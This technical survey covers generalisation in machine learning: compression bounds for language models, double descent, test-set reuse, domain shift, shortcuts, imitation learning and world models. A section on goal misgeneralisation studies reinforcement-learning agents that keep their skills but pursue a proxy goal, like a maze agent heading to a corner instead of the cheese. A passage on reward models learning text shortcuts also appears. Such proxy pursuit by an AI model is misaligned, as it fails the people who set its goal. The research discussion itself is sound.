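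The main quantity in the bound is C, roughly the compressed size of the model in nats divided by the number of training tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, Finzi and colleagues estimate the terms as follows.

| Source of the term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C times the log-loss of random guessing, which is about 11 | 1.22 |
| Smoothing | 0.47 |
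| Loss of accuracy from quantisation | 0.10 |
| Variation in the loss from token to token | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.8 |

Training loss in this example is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees an expected loss of at most 3.8 nats. That is well below the loss from random guessing but nearly double the training loss. The bound improved with scale in the Pythia family, whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. This result excludes the largest model, which failed to quantise properly.

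*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the description by encoding the training process instead of the parameters. A student model generates possible training batches using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A teacher model, which learns from real data, selects one batch, and the student trains on it. The code records only which batch the teacher selected. This takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so few bits are needed when the two already agree. Anyone with the starting model and the list of selections can rebuild the student without the teacher.

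For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this code needs about 1 bit per parameter. At 1 bit, the formula of Finzi and colleagues gives a gap of roughly 0.7 nats per token, compared with about 2.1 for 4-bit quantisation with no loss of accuracy. Qiu and colleagues find that the bits per parameter keep falling as models grow, so their bound tightens with scale. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, training loss kept falling, but the bound was lowest after about one pass.

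These results help explain why huge models need not overfit, but the bounds are too loose for choosing between models. A bound of 0.7 nats can't determine which of two language models is better when their training losses differ by 0.05. Finzi and colleagues also bound only the expected loss on freshly drawn next tokens that follow contexts in the training data, so their result doesn't show how the model performs on new contexts. Requential coding gives a bound for the student model it trains, so a developer who wants a bound for an existing model gets one for a student that imitates it.

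Bounds are easier to obtain when the learner chooses something smaller than a whole model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from a pretrained model and counts only the information in the later update to its parameters. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the gap for prompts, the instructions given to a fixed model, using a prior that favours plausible prompts.

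### Perfect fit without overfitting

A model that fits its sample perfectly, noise included, can still do well on fresh data. Exact formulas give the error for linear regression on 100 examples whose labels are pure noise with a variance of 1 and whose features are independent, normally distributed random numbers. With more than 100 features, many settings of the weights fit the labels exactly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over possible samples.

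| Number of features | Training error | Error on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.00 |
| 110 | 0 | 12.11 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 |

As a model grows, its error on fresh data rises until the model is just large enough to fit every label, then falls. If the labels contain a real pattern, the error usually also falls before this rise, hence the name double descent. With about 100 features, fitting the noise takes very large weights. With 1,000, many small weights can fit it together, and their combined effect on a fresh example is slight. Keeping the weights small can also lose real signal, about nine tenths of it if all 1,000 features mattered equally.

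Among the first three models in the table, the one with the lowest training error has the highest error on fresh data. The last three have the same training error, but their errors on fresh data range from 12.11 to 1.11. Comparing them requires another measurement, such as the size of the weights or the error on data kept out of training.

Some learners have no second descent. Boyd and colleagues point out that with unlimited memory, the device that extracts the most work stores the training string and treats every other string as impossible.

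Information bounds can miss harmless memorisation of this kind. Suppose half of all examples concern one common item, whose label is always +1. The other half concern items drawn from a billion rare ones, with random labels of +1 or −1. A model assigns each item a weight, and the squared weights can sum to at most 1. Its loss on an example is (1 − weight × label)/2. After 10,000 examples, the best-fitting model gives the common item a weight of 0.9999 and each of the roughly 5,000 rare items in the sample a weight of 0.0002 or −0.0002.

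Anyone who inspects the weights can recover every rare example in the sample. The weights therefore hold about 69,000 nats of information about the sample, which makes the mutual-information bound on the generalization gap 1.9 and the conditional mutual information (CMI) bound 1.02. Both bounds are uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The actual gap is 0.00005, because the model stores each rare example in a weight too small to have much effect on the loss.

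In this example, rounding the weights to two decimal places deletes the memorised items and barely changes the loss, so a compression bound on the rounded model works well. The example is a stochastic convex optimisation problem, in which the loss is a convex function of the parameters. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) studies how much information about the sample learners must carry in such problems. It shows that a learner with bounded information can be replaced by a discrete one that carries even less, though the sample size changes somewhat. A lower bound on the information discrete learners must carry therefore limits what any amount of rounding can achieve.

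### Using a test set more than once

Developers usually compare finished models on a test set, a sample kept out of training. A single model's score on this set is unbiased. But once developers use the scores to decide what to build next, later models depend on the test set, and the mutual-information bound applies to that set as it does to a training sample.

Choosing among a fixed list of models makes a test set only slightly less reliable, as the example of 1,000 guessers showed. Building new models from earlier scores can make it much less reliable. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. They keep each set that scores above 50%, reverse the answers in each set that scores below 50%, and then answer each question by majority vote. The vote scores about 60% on this test and 50% on any new one. The person learns only whether each submission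 scored above or below 50%, but together these results can carry up to 693 nats of information. The bound then allows an expected gap of 0.19, compared with 0.019 for picking the best of the 1,000 submissions.

Adaptive data analysis is the study of situations like this, in which earlier answers from a dataset shape later questions. Russo and Zou give the example of a scientist who has gene measurements from 1,000 people at three points in time. He plots the average activity of all the genes, notices a jump between the last two points, and decides to study that period. He then drops the genes with low activity and reports the remaining gene most strongly correlated with weight change. Russo and Zou expect the plot to add less bias than the final choice of gene, since an average over all genes reveals little about the noise in any one correlation. They also recommend adding some randomness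 to the selection to reduce the information it can carry.

Ordinary model development rarely extracts test answers as efficiently as the majority vote does. Developers also often compare variants of one design, whose scores tend to be too high by similar amounts. The bound alone cannot show how much reliability a particular test set has lost, because that depends on how people used the scores.

Contamination has a more direct effect on test scores. If test questions appear in the training data, the score partly measures fit to that data. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 100 of them were in the training data of model A but not of model B. Model A answers 60% of the unseen questions and 95 of the 100 leaked ones correctly, so it scores 63.5%. Model B scores 62% and ranks below A, although it is the better model. If B had also trained on the leaked questions and answered 95 of them correctly,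 it would have scored 65.3% and ranked first. Both scores would be too high, but by similar amounts. Removing the leaked questions from the test also restores the correct order, provided someone can search the training data to identify them.

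## A shift between the record and the target

The bounds on the generalisation gap apply when future data come from the same source as the record. Often the source changes, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a spam filter gets a new user, or a bookmaker changes which bets are on offer. Even someone who knew the old source perfectly could not work out from that alone how the target differs from it.

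### Two coins and one bit of notes

Suppose each round of the coin game has two coins, A and B, and the bettor has room to write down only one result. The bookmaker then takes bets on just one of the coins. During training, the bookmaker takes bets on A in 90% of rounds, so notes on A are worth 0.9 doublings per round and notes on B are worth 0.1. Later, the bookmaker takes bets on A in only 10% of rounds, so notes on A are worth 0.1 doublings per round and notes on B are worth 0.9.

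The game follows Sudo's construction, in which two updates store the same amount of information, here one bit, but have different payoffs on the training tasks. That payoff counts as a fit score because it uses only the old frequencies. The notes on A score higher, but they are the worse choice after the shift.

A milder shift would not have changed the ranking. If the bookmaker had cut A's share from 90% to 60%, notes on A would have lost a third of their value but still ranked first, at 0.6 doublings against 0.4. The order changes only when A's share drops below half. For shifts among a fixed set of tasks, Sudo shows that a memory's value changes by at most the product of its highest value on any one task and the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in the task frequencies). In the coin game this limit is 0.8 doublings, and notes on A lose exactly that much.

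A shift can also expose an earlier loss of information. Suppose the bookmaker offers only B for a while, and the bettor erases an old note on A to make room. The erasure doesn't affect the bettor's winnings until bets on A return, when the bettor misses out on a doubling of their money.

### What limits the error on a new target

For classifiers that choose between two labels, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for every candidate at once:

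target error ≤ source error + D + λ.

- The source error is how often the classifier is wrong on the distribution that produced the record.
- D compares how often two candidates disagree with each other on the source and on the target. It is the largest difference between these rates for any pair of candidates.
- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single candidate achieves.

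To prove the bound, let h be the classifier in use and h* the candidate that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most D higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus D, plus the source and target errors of h*, which sum to λ.

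Only the source error can be estimated from the record alone. Estimating D also requires inputs from the target, but no labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergences of this kind by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. Using a finite sample adds another term to the bound. With a million unlabelled inputs from each side and a fairly simple set of candidates (a VC dimension of 10), this term is about 0.07 at 95% confidence.

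λ depends on the error of h* on the target, so nobody can estimate it without target labels. Suppose 30% of all email consists of newsletters, which earlier users wanted and a new user regards as spam. The new user's inbox looks just like everyone else's, so D is zero. But any filter that handles newsletters correctly for the earlier users handles them wrongly for the new one, which makes λ at least 0.3. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in typical applications, since people mostly agree on what spam is. That is an assumption about the target, and no amount of source data can confirm it.

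*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that making source and target inputs look more alike may not help when no candidate model does well on both. Several adaptation methods match inputs this way. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that they often match the wrong attributes, such as a photograph's background. On three image benchmarks with misleading correlations and few target examples, most existing methods transferred poorly to the target, and some did worse than ordinary training on the source.

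The bound is also a weak guide to ranking classifiers. It still holds when source and target are swapped, so a classifier's two error rates differ by at most D + λ. If D is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, the difference is at most 0.14, and by the 2e rule only classifiers whose source errors differ by more than 0.28 are certain to keep their order on the target. Two classifiers with source errors of 0.05 and 0.08 could therefore reverse order.

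A few labelled target examples help. Training can then minimise a weighted average of the two errors, with weight α on target error and 1 − α on source error. This average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(D + λ), so at α = 0.5 the bound falls from 0.14 to 0.07. Putting more weight on a small target sample brings back overfitting, so the best α usually lies between 0 and 1. In experiments on classifying the sentiment of reviews, Ben-David and colleagues found that such a weight worked better than using either dataset alone or counting every example equally.

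### Proportional and threshold loss

Two memories that hold the same number of bits can be affected very differently by the same amount of change in what they record. Suppose a bettor has noted the results of 20 coin tosses and earns $1 more for each result they know than they would by guessing. Another person has noted the 20-digit binary code of a safe that contains $25, and may try eight codes. Then some of the coins are tossed again, or the safe's owner replaces some digits at random. Both people know which results or digits were replaced, but not the new values.

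| Bits changed | Value of the notes on the coins | Value of the note on the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $25 |
| 3 | $17 | $25 |
| 4 | $16 | $12.50 |
| 6 | $14 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $10 | $0.20 |
| 20 | $0 | $0 |

Each changed coin costs $1, whatever happens to the others. The code keeps its full value through three changed digits, because the remaining tries are enough to test all eight possibilities. Each further change halves the chance of opening the safe. The code is therefore worth more than the note about the coins after a shift of three bits, but less after a shift of four.

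Sudo proves both patterns for physical devices. The proportional loss is exact. The threshold result depends on a constant that Sudo assumes is finite but cannot quantify, whereas the arithmetic for the safe needs only a count of the possible codes. In both versions, the threshold depends on the lock as well as the note. Doubling the number of tries can cover one more changed digit, and changes to digits the lock ignores do no harm.

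### Accuracy on the line

In measurements, models often keep their ranking when the data shifts, even though worst-case bounds allow almost any ranking. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and measured each one's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

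| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A new test set made in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A new test set made in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects | Different lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
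| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy usually fell under the shift, but predictably, so the original scores were a poor guide mostly to how accurate a model would be, and less to how it would rank. On CIFAR-10, neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line relating accuracy before the shift to accuracy after it. Training for longer, adding data or changing the settings moved a model along that line.

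An R² near 1, like a high Kendall's tau, does not show which of the two best models is better. In the wildlife results, pretrained models and models trained from scratch also followed different lines, so a single accuracy score could not rank a mixture of them.

### Equal fit, unequal value

Miller and colleagues found a clear exception in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images where the task is to detect breast cancer. The shifted images come from a hospital not in the training data and differ mainly in how laboratories stained and scanned the tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained large after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, reduced the spread but didn't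 remove it.

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. The record and the training procedure leave several solutions equally good, and chance details such as the random seed determine which one training produces. A bettor who has only ever seen coins A and B land the same way faces the same problem, because a note on either coin fits the record perfectly. The fit score can't distinguish the solutions, so choosing between them requires information that does. More tissue from the same hospitals would mostly add cases on which the models already give the same answers.

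In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) point to a similar result for language. Copies of the language model BERT trained with different random seeds scored about the same on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, but their scores varied widely on HANS, a different test of the same skill.

### When the line slopes down

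Teney and colleagues went back to Camelyon17 to look for cases where higher accuracy at the old hospitals came with lower accuracy at the new one. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, further training raised accuracy at the old hospitals slightly and lowered it at the new one. To cover a wider range of solutions, they also trained sets of 24 classifiers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. The inverse relationship was obvious in these sets, but among the weaker models, accuracy at the old and new hospitals rose together. This suggests that accuracy at the new hospital rises with training up to a point and then falls.

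They also showed how an experiment can miss this. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Comparing many architectures at the end of training, as earlier studies had done, is therefore little help in choosing which pass to stop at. Teney and colleagues found downward slopes to varying degrees on four of five other datasets. On two of them, *waterbirds* and a collection of arXiv papers, the pass with the best source accuracy was often a poor choice for the target.

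These findings are compatible with the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found. A developer can usually trust source accuracy when choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but has much less reason to trust it when choosing between checkpoints of a single strong model, where it barely varies.

The usual cause of a downward slope is a shortcut, a correlation that improves predictions on the source and worsens them on the target. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient during an X-ray. The token's position and the rate of pneumonia both differed between hospitals, so the token was informative within the record.

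Suppose an object's shape gives the right label for 85% of both training and target images, while its colour gives the right label for 98% of training images. A model that uses colour will then do better in training than one that uses shape. The colour model will still be better on the target if colour is right for 90% of images there, but the shape model will be better if colour is right for only 80%, even though colour is still strongly correlated with the label in the same direction. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the extreme case, in which the correlation reverses. As colour became more reliable in training, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model rose to nearly 99% on the source data and fell to 14% on the target. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both.

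The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt benchmarks that show a clean upward line. If colour is right for 90% of the images in the shifted test set, the colour model wins on both source and target. Source accuracy then tracks value on that benchmark, but the results don't show what happens when the shortcut fails. Teney and colleagues mention a related explanation for the upward lines, that many benchmarks contain only mild shifts. A straight line on such a benchmark is good evidence about other mild shifts but weak evidence about severe ones.

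Whether a correlation is causal matters less here than whether it lasts. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the moon. Artificial light would not affect the tides, but a model could still use brightness to predict them reasonably well, as long as no one installed street lamps that changed the brightness independently of the moon.

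Reward models, which score answers in place of human judges, also learn shortcuts. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models for questions about images and reports that some of their accuracy came from patterns in the text alone. These patterns worked on test data from the same source as the training data but failed elsewhere. A training method designed to counter them raised average accuracy on six shifted test sets from 68.1% to 78.5%.

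Removing shortcuts can lower accuracy on ordinary data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixtures of ordinary questions and questions on which shortcuts mislead. As the share of misleading questions grew, both models got better at kinds of misleading questions they had not trained on and worse at ordinary questions. Someone choosing between versions by their accuracy on ordinary questions would have picked the more fragile ones. Noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on ordinary data rises, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024).

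### Goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and a shortcut can be a different goal from the intended one. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn almost the same reward in training. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that learned to go to the corner still navigates the maze skilfully but misses the cheese. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy goal.

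*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of shift by sorting the possible environments, called levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. A proxy-distinguishing shift raises the share of distinguishing levels from α in training to β in deployment, and the remaining levels are non-distinguishing.

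Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training stops at some policy within ε of the best average return. If α is at most ε, training could stop at a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best true return there. This is possible because a policy that pursues the proxy can lose at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average in training. If α is 1%, the policy falls at most 0.01 short of the best average return in training. If every deployment level is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than half of the possible return in deployment.

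Training return ranks the two goals correctly as long as α is above zero, but the difference may be too small to affect training. At α = 0 both goals get the same return, which is a case of underspecification. The theorem shows only that an agent could learn the wrong goal. Which goal it learns depends on the training procedure.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an alternative, which is to minimise the agent's worst-case regret. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return, and an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. In their main setting, the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and has no regret. A policy within ε of this ideal has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore under any shift among those levels. If a mouse ignored the cheese, the adversary would easily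 find levels where its regret is high.

They compared the two approaches in three small grid worlds, including the maze with the corner. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the worlds until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, while 1% was enough in the third. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1%. When given the true best return on each level, the most flexible of these methods generalised correctly in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

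In practice, the adversary has to estimate the best possible return. In a world with keys and chests, where agents rarely get high returns on distinguishing levels by chance, the same flexible method with estimated returns did worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs a way to produce distinguishing levels and a reward signal that still reflects the true goal in those levels. If the designers' reward is wrong in those rare cases, minimising regret trains the agent on that wrong reward.

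### Shifts that a learner causes

In the coin game, the bettor's notes do not affect which coin the bookmaker offers. Sudo's framework excludes such effects, but a learner that acts cannot avoid changing the inputs it receives later. A driver who steers slightly to the left has a different view of the road a moment later. A language model writing a long answer continues its own text, and a model trained against a reward model drifts towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

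Imitation learning is the simplest case. The record contains the situations an expert met and the actions the expert took. The learner trains to predict those actions and then takes over, so its own mistakes can lead it into situations the expert never met. Suppose a learner makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps in the expert's situations, and each task has 100 steps. On the expert's runs, it averages 0.1 mistakes per task. When the learner is acting, if every step after its first mistake is also a mistake, it averages about five per task.

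Low log-loss limits this damage when there are finitely many actions. Consider whole runs, each a sequence of situations and actions. Given the same situation and action, the world responds in the same way to the expert and to the learner, so these responses cancel when one compares the probabilities of a run. What remains is

KL(expert's runs‖learner's runs) = total excess log-loss over a run,

where the log-loss is measured in the expert's situations, the ones in the record. If the total payoff of a run lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality then limits the learner's shortfall to √(KL/2).

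The limit is tighter for an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. The learner's average chance of matching such an expert for a whole run is at least e^(−KL), so the shortfall is at most 1 − e^(−KL), which is less than KL. With an excess log-loss of 0.0001 nats per step, a learner loses at most 1% of the payoff over 100 steps. This holds however badly the learner behaves after its first mistake, because low log-loss makes a first mistake unlikely. But it requires low expected log-loss on new runs by the expert, not just on the runs in the sample.

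Continuous actions remove this protection. A learner that outputs a single steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, and when it misses, its log-loss is infinite. Developers therefore often measure the distance between the two angles instead, but a small distance guarantees much less than a small log-loss does.

Suppose a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane halves at every step if nobody steers, and steering by u adds u to it:

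next position = position/2 + u.

The expert starts in the centre and stays there, so the record contains only position 0 and action 0. One learner always steers by 0.002, and another steers by 0.001 plus 1.5 times its position. On the record, the second learner has half the error of the first.

When they drive, the first learner settles at 0.004 from the centre. The second moves to twice its previous position plus 0.001 at every step, so it is about 1 from the centre after 10 steps and more than 1,000 after 20. Its error grows exponentially even though the vehicle is stable on its own and the expert drove it perfectly. This happens because the second learner responds wrongly to being off-centre, and the record contains no off-centre positions.

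A single recorded recovery would have been enough to rank the learners correctly. At a position of 0.1, an expert who returns straight to the centre steers by −0.05. The first learner's action there differs from the expert's by 0.052, and the second's by 0.201.

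## Surplus information in the record

Surplus information in the training record is worthless from the start, because no decision the model is used for would ever depend on it. This differs from a shift, after which what the model learned loses value because those decisions have changed.

### One useful coin and ten junk coins

Suppose the record lists eleven fair coins, but the bookmaker only ever takes bets on one of them. The notebook holds ten digits.

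| Note | Bits stored | Value in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The useful coin only | 1 | 1 |
| All ten junk coins | 10 | 0 |
| The useful coin and nine junk coins | 10 | 1 |

Sudo proves the reversal for the first two notes, for any number n ≥ 2 of junk coins and a notebook of n digits. The note that fits better is worthless, even though the bets never change. The third note fits as well as the second, so if all three are candidates, there is no strict misalignment, and the score only fails to separate a worthless note from a good one.

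How much that matters depends on how many useless coins the record lists. A bettor who fills the ten digits with the results of ten coins picked at random from the eleven will include the useful one ten times out of eleven. If the record lists 1,000 coins and only one is useful, the chance falls to 1%.

The reversal also depends on the notebook being too small for the whole record, because junk does harm in this game only by taking up room. Removing the junk makes fit and value agree again. In Sudo's version, more copies of the useful result replace the junk, so each of the original notes stores one bit and is worth one doubling.

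Sudo points out that "overfitting" covers two different failures here. One is keeping notes on junk, which are worthless on every task. The other is keeping notes on a coin that the bookmaker later stops offering, which are useful until then. Only the second failure makes the payoff lower on the target than in training, so a test that looks only for this drop will miss the junk.

### Stored information that does not predict

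Physicists have a measure of useless memory that does not involve betting. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) considers a small system, such as a molecule, whose state s responds to a changing signal x. The system's memory is the mutual information between its state and the current signal, and its predictive power is the mutual information between its state and the next signal. Memory minus predictive power is the nonpredictive information, also called nostalgia.

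They prove that this difference has an exact cost in energy. When the signal changes from x to x′, the work done on the system equals its change in energy. Its free energy is its average energy minus kT times the entropy of s given the signal. The work lost in the step is therefore

work − change in free energy = kT [H(s|x′) − H(s|x)] = kT [I(s;x) − I(s;x′)],

with information in nats. Suppose the signal is 0 or 1 and keeps its value 90% of the time, and the state always matches the current signal. The memory is 1 bit and the predictive power is 0.531 bits, so the system wastes 0.469 bits' worth of work, or about 0.33 kT, at every step. If the signal were a series of fair coin tosses, it would waste the whole bit.

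Over many steps, the total nonpredictive information is only a lower limit on the waste, because the system also loses energy as it settles after each change. *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (Quenneville and Sivak, 2018) found that in simple models, that information accounts for all the waste when the signal changes very slowly.

Predictive information can also be surplus. If someone turns over a junk coin at regular intervals, its position is perfectly predictable, so notes on it are predictive, but they are worthless if nobody takes bets on the coin. Identifying surplus information therefore requires specifying what the predictions are for.

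Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, do this by naming a second variable. Their example is recorded speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, and it loses nothing if the words are what matter. If the aim is to identify the speaker, the relevant variable is the speaker's identity, and a transcript leaves out most of what is needed. For a record X, a relevant variable Y and a compressed version T, the method minimises

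I(T;X) − β I(T;Y),

where β sets how many bits of storage a bit of relevant information is worth. In the coin game, Y is the useful coin. At β = 2, the note on the ten junk coins scores 10, the useful coin with nine junk coins scores 8, a blank page scores 0 and the useful coin alone scores −1, the lowest possible.

In the general solution, two values of the input X are likely to get the same code if they lead to similar predictions about Y, however different they are otherwise. Tishby and colleagues assume that the joint distribution of X and Y is known. A learner can therefore use the method to decide what to keep once someone has chosen Y, but cannot use it to choose Y from the record alone.

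### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

A bettor knows which coin each note describes, but a classifier has no such guide to which input features are relevant, so it may base its predictions on irrelevant ones. Surplus information can then harm those predictions even when there is plenty of room to store it.

Sanyal and colleagues analyse a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and chooses a label by the sign of the total score. A few signal features determine the true label. The rest are nuisance features, and the shift changes only those. Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features and the shift moves each one independently, with a spread of at most σ. The theorem has three conditions, all of them on the trained classifier:

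- Each nuisance weight in use has a size between τ and M.
- The average shift works against the classifier, lowering its score by at least γ per unit of total nuisance weight.
- Before the shift, no positive score exceeds τγk.

If C is the highest positive score, an example with a positive score then gets a negative one after the shift with probability at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)²/(2σ²M²).

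The result comes from many small changes adding up. Suppose 100 nuisance features each have a weight of 0.1, and a shift moves each one by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The score then falls by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so a score of 1 turns negative with a probability of at least 99.97%. With ten such features, the average fall is 0.5 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

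Label noise (wrong labels in the training data) explains why a classifier would have so many nuisance weights. The signal features cannot account for a wrong label, so a classifier that fits every label must use nuisance features too. At a fixed rate of noise, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels. In simulations with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% label noise, more data raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it after the shift. Without label noise, more data raised accuracy both on the training distribution and after the shift.

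The image experiments show that label noise alone is not enough. In one experiment, a network learned to tell handwritten digits below five from the rest, using images whose colour was correlated with the label. The test images had a weaker correlation and no wrong labels. Among models that fitted every training label, those with higher accuracy before this shift also had higher accuracy after it when label noise was low, but lower accuracy after it when label noise was high. Sanyal and colleagues call this inverse relationship "accuracy on the wrong line".

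They also trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, adding label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among models that fitted the noisy labels perfectly, the two accuracies were inversely related. They were positively related without the noise. They were also positively related, but more weakly, among models that early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size had kept from fitting all the noisy labels. Further tests indicated that the inverse relationship also required the misleading correlation. A noise rate this high is unusual, and the theorem doesn't predict which training procedures will produce a classifier that meets its conditions. The practical warning is mainly against training a model until it fits every label in a noisy dataset.

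### World models that learn the scenery

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a world model that predicts what will happen after each action, and uses it to plan. Developers usually train the world model to predict accurately, but its purpose is to help the agent earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this difference in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and measured it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot run.

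Across 1,000 models of the first task and 2,400 of the second, better likelihood tended to go with higher reward when likelihood was measured on expert runs. There was no clear trend on data covering the full range of situations, because much of the likelihood then came from situations the agent would never meet.

Lambert and colleagues also took a trained cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The altered model earned 98 and had a slightly better likelihood. This shows that a model can earn much less reward at a similar likelihood, but not that ordinary training often produces such a model. Giving more weight to situations near an expert's path improved results on small datasets, though it required knowing a good path in advance.

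A cleaner test keeps the total error fixed and varies how much of it falls on relevant details. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world described by twelve numbers. Six describe the agent, a key and a door, and the other six describe colours and moving objects that have no effect on the task. Two models had almost the same total prediction error, 0.151 and 0.152. Planning succeeded 97% of the time with the first, whose errors were all in the irrelevant numbers, and 37% of the time with the second, whose errors were mostly in the relevant ones.

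Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25, where −1 would be perfect, but it was −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone. However, Wang and colleagues designed their planner to read only the relevant numbers, so irrelevant errors could not have affected it. They also knew which numbers were relevant, and when they instead estimated relevance from a learned model, as most developers would have to, the result was negative. Relevance also changed with the task. In a second task, one of the colours showed which of two goals was safe, and models with the same total error changed places in the ranking.

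Researchers deliberately put the errors into grid-world models of this kind, but models trained on video acquire similar errors through their training loss. When a model learns by reconstructing images, the loss gives a pixel of background as much weight as a pixel of the robot. *Segment to Focus* (2026), a paper on learning from video with distractors, shows a world model reproducing an irrelevant background video and camera shake in fine detail. When the loss covered only the region around the agent, the model still reproduced the agent sharply but blurred the background.

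Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more general remedy. A planner repeatedly computes the Bellman update

expected [reward + γ v(next state)],

where v estimates how good each state is and γ discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same updates for all of them. Suppose a small model of a street can learn the pattern of either one traffic light or ten flashing billboards. Learning the billboards saves up to 10 bits of log-loss per step and learning the light saves up to 1, so maximum likelihood selects the billboards. If reward and v depend only on the light, the model of the light gives all the right updates.

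The requirement can be much weaker than full accuracy. With 100 states and four actions, a table of transition probabilities has 39,600 free numbers. If the planner needs correct updates for only ten independent functions v, up to 36,000 can remain free under Grimm and colleagues' formula. As the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models qualify, until only the true one does. In their experiments, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models of the same size, especially when the models were small. However, such a model may lack information needed for a different task.

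*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) drops image reconstruction altogether. Its model compresses the history of observations into a state that must predict the reward and the next state as well as the full history could. A state that kept every detail would also pass this test, so the pressure to discard distractors comes from limiting the state's capacity. This limit helps because the score rewards only what the agent needs, whereas the small notebook in the coin game caused trouble because the score rewarded irrelevant details.

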